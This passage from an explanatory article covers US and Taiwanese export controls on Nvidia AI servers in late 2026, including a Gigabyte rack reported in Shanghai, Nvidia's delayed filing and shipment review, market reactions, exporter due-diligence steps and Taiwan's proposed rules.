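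Gigabyte said the number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026), the company had first obtained an American export licence and considered itself a victim. It was comparing its internal records with customs papers and had asked the customer for proof of where the rack was. Gigabyte could not yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai, but said it would stop supplying the customer and pursue it for breach of contract if the customer had resold the machine.

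If Bloomberg and Gigabyte are both right, the rack reached China even though its export was licensed. A licence records what the exporter and buyer said at the time of sale, and nobody has to inspect the rack afterwards unless the licence or the sales contract requires it. Kung's plan would not have made Gigabyte's shipment a crime without proof of intent to send the rack on to China.

### Nvidia's notice and the reported pause

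Nvidia disclosed the review in a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report would be late. The company said it was checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and how the findings might affect its accounts. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (from the newsletter Second Order by TKN, 2026) gives a detailed account of the disclosure. Press accounts do not identify the products or customers involved, and the review is not an admission that anyone broke the rules.

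The same notice covered a board investigation that began on 8 November. The board is examining chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the data-centre business whose affiliates Washington blacklisted later that month, and whether anyone broke export control rules. *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report, Discloses Probe of Former Executive’s Supermicro Ties* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board is also looking into a former Nvidia executive's connections with Super Micro.

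Nvidia also reported material weaknesses in its internal controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed. It said senior managers had not disclosed relationships as company policy required, and staff had not passed hotline reports to the right people. These failures matter for export control too, because companies often learn of diversion from employees who report suspicious orders. In the Keelung case, prosecutors accuse an Nvidia manager of hiding the truth from colleagues.

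The Financial Times reported that Nvidia asked Taiwanese server assemblers to pause shipments so it could comply with the latest US controls. NOWnews named Compal and Asus among them and said that even orders Nvidia had already approved would need another review. This went beyond the November halt, which concerned four destinations. It is unclear whether the paused orders are the shipments mentioned in Nvidia's notice.

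Asus said its server business and deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal said its operations were normal, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026). In the replies as reported, neither company denied that Nvidia made the request. A large manufacturer could hold back several orders and still truthfully call its operations normal.

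Kung said on 8 December that he had received no word of delays, "at least" not from the American side, PTS reported. He called the talk of delayed shipments an inference by outsiders, according to 三立新聞網. But Nvidia could ask for delays privately, and neither it nor Washington would necessarily tell the ministry. Gigabyte had also already said that it was holding orders for Southeast Asia, so Kung's answer can't mean that no Taiwanese company had delayed anything. The evidence for the pause in Taiwan is therefore the newspaper's account.

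### The fall in Taiwan's share index

Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1% on Monday 7 December, the first trading day after Nvidia's notice. Investors had reason to worry about server shipments, but they were also reacting to bad news about Nvidia. The company's shares had fallen 7.8% in New York the previous Friday, after it missed a quarterly reporting deadline for the first time since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Many of Taiwan's largest companies depend on Nvidia's orders, so their shares would probably have fallen even if the notice had not mentioned Taiwan.

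The ministry had confirmed on Sunday evening that it was studying wider controls, and some investors may have sold because of that. The share prices alone do not show how much each cause contributed. On 8 December the index fell by more than 600 points in early trading, then recovered to close 90 points higher, at 38,976. The gain offset only a small part of Monday's loss of roughly 2,100 points, and foreign investors sold a net NT$24.9 billion of shares that day.

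### What an exporter now has to check

If a cloud company in Malaysia orders 40 B300 servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the manufacturer must do a good deal of work under the American rules before shipping them.

The manufacturer first has to classify the product. The US entries cover AI chips, computers that contain them, and other products that contain them but that Washington controls mainly for another reason, such as encryption. The manufacturer has to check the configuration it is shipping, not just the model name, and consult Taiwan's own lists too.

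The manufacturer then has to find out who the buyer is. Searching the American and Taiwanese entity lists takes minutes, but under the November rule exporters are also expected to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries, which can require company registers from several countries. If the buyer claims the exemption for American companies, the manufacturer needs evidence of where the parent company is headquartered and has to report the sale. A payment from an unrelated company would be a reason to stop, as it should have been in Keelung.

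A genuine buyer may still rent the servers to someone else, so the manufacturer has to ask about the buyer's customers. If the Malaysian company planned to rent 30 of the 40 servers to a Chinese AI developer, it would exceed the remote access limit, and the sale would need a licence for that reason as well as for its destination. If a buyer in Japan had the same plan, the sale would need a licence only because of the plan. The remote access limit applies only if the manufacturer has "knowledge" of the plan, in the broad American sense.

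Inspecting the site is the best test of whether the order makes sense. Forty of these servers need about 560 kilowatts plus cooling, and an independent inspector can check whether the buyer's contract with the building's owner provides for that. After installation, the inspector should return to match serial numbers and check that the machines run, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed auditors dummy servers.

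Finally, the manufacturer has to keep the records, generally for five years under US rules. The November rule amends the US regulations on reporting and recordkeeping. Good records let Gigabyte identify the rack's original buyer within days, though they did not show where the rack had gone. Such records could also help a Taiwanese company avoid a criminal fine under the test in the GIGAIPC case.

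American lawmakers have pressed for even more caution. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the US Senate Banking Committee, they said that chip companies may need "heightened diligence" where their products are at risk of diversion. They noted that a company can break the rules by helping someone else violate them, as well as by exporting goods itself.

Most of these checks cost nearly as much for four servers as for 400, which helps explain why manufacturers have been turning away small, unfamiliar customers. Some may be fronts for Chinese buyers, but others will be universities or young companies with no practical way to prove they are not.

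### Briefings, inspections and penalties

On 8 December, Kung described three safeguards: outreach to companies beforehand, inspections during the export process and punishment afterwards. The ministry's 18 briefings for businesses in 2026 are part of the outreach.

Outreach mainly helps companies that want to comply. A briefing can teach a sales manager to question a strange payment, but it would not have stopped the defendants in Keelung, who allegedly knew Nvidia's rules well enough to plan around them. Customs inspections had more effect in that case, stopping the last 56 servers.

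Punishment is the weakest of the three safeguards for AI servers, because prosecutors still have no export offence to charge. Kung's plan would mainly strengthen punishment, though requiring a permit would also give customs officers another document to check.

### Industry requests and growth in 2027

Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, said that stricter American supervision would make little difference to companies that already checked their customers. He urged members of Taiwan's computer industry association to know their final users. His argument works best for large companies with compliance departments, since a small distributor would have to set up such checks almost from nothing.

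Technology companies also asked the government for a way to certify "non-red" supply chains, meaning ones without Chinese involvement, so that they would have a clear standard to follow, PTS reported. Certification could save manufacturers from each investigating the same buyer. But a buyer could change after the check, and a smuggler could buy a certified company, much as Flying Tiger allegedly took control of a company in Japan. Exporters would still have to check each order, and Washington would not have to accept a Taiwanese certificate.

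Economists are more concerned about how much of Taiwan's growth depends on this one industry. The government expects the economy to have grown 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate in 48 years. The Industrial Technology Research Institute forecasts that manufacturing output will grow another 13% in 2027. It expects 19.9% growth in electronics and information products, but only 1% to 1.4% in chemicals and consumer goods. Other industries are growing too slowly to make up the difference if server orders stall.

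Lin Chang-ching, a professor in the forecasting group at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, said that the outcome depended on whether companies could work through their future orders. If they could not, forecasters might have to lower their estimates for 2027. Lin did not estimate the possible loss. Southeast Asia has become an important destination for Taiwan's exports, which reached US$18.46 billion to the region in October, 83.8% more than a year earlier. But that figure includes all goods, and many of the servers in it will still qualify for licences.

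Some of those sales may also have been for diversion to China. If a server ordered in Malaysia was always going to Shanghai, stopping the shipment costs Taiwan revenue from a sale that American law already prohibited, and spares the manufacturer an investigation.

For honest sellers, much of the cost comes from not knowing what the rules allow. A company that cannot tell whether a customer is acceptable will refuse the order or wait, as some manufacturers did in November. If Taiwan published a precise performance threshold and said what evidence it expected about buyers, companies could approve ordinary orders faster and defend their decisions later. But companies can still stop permitted sales when a rule is clear. The November rule names the countries and gives a numerical threshold, yet Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments that the rule would have allowed with a licence.

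Taiwan's plan would add less to these commercial costs than the American rule has if it covered the same products and applied only to China, where manufacturers have few lawful sales left to lose. If the ministry required permits for every destination, each order from Malaysia would need approval from both the Taiwanese and American governments. The ministry could limit the delay by accepting the documents used in the American application.
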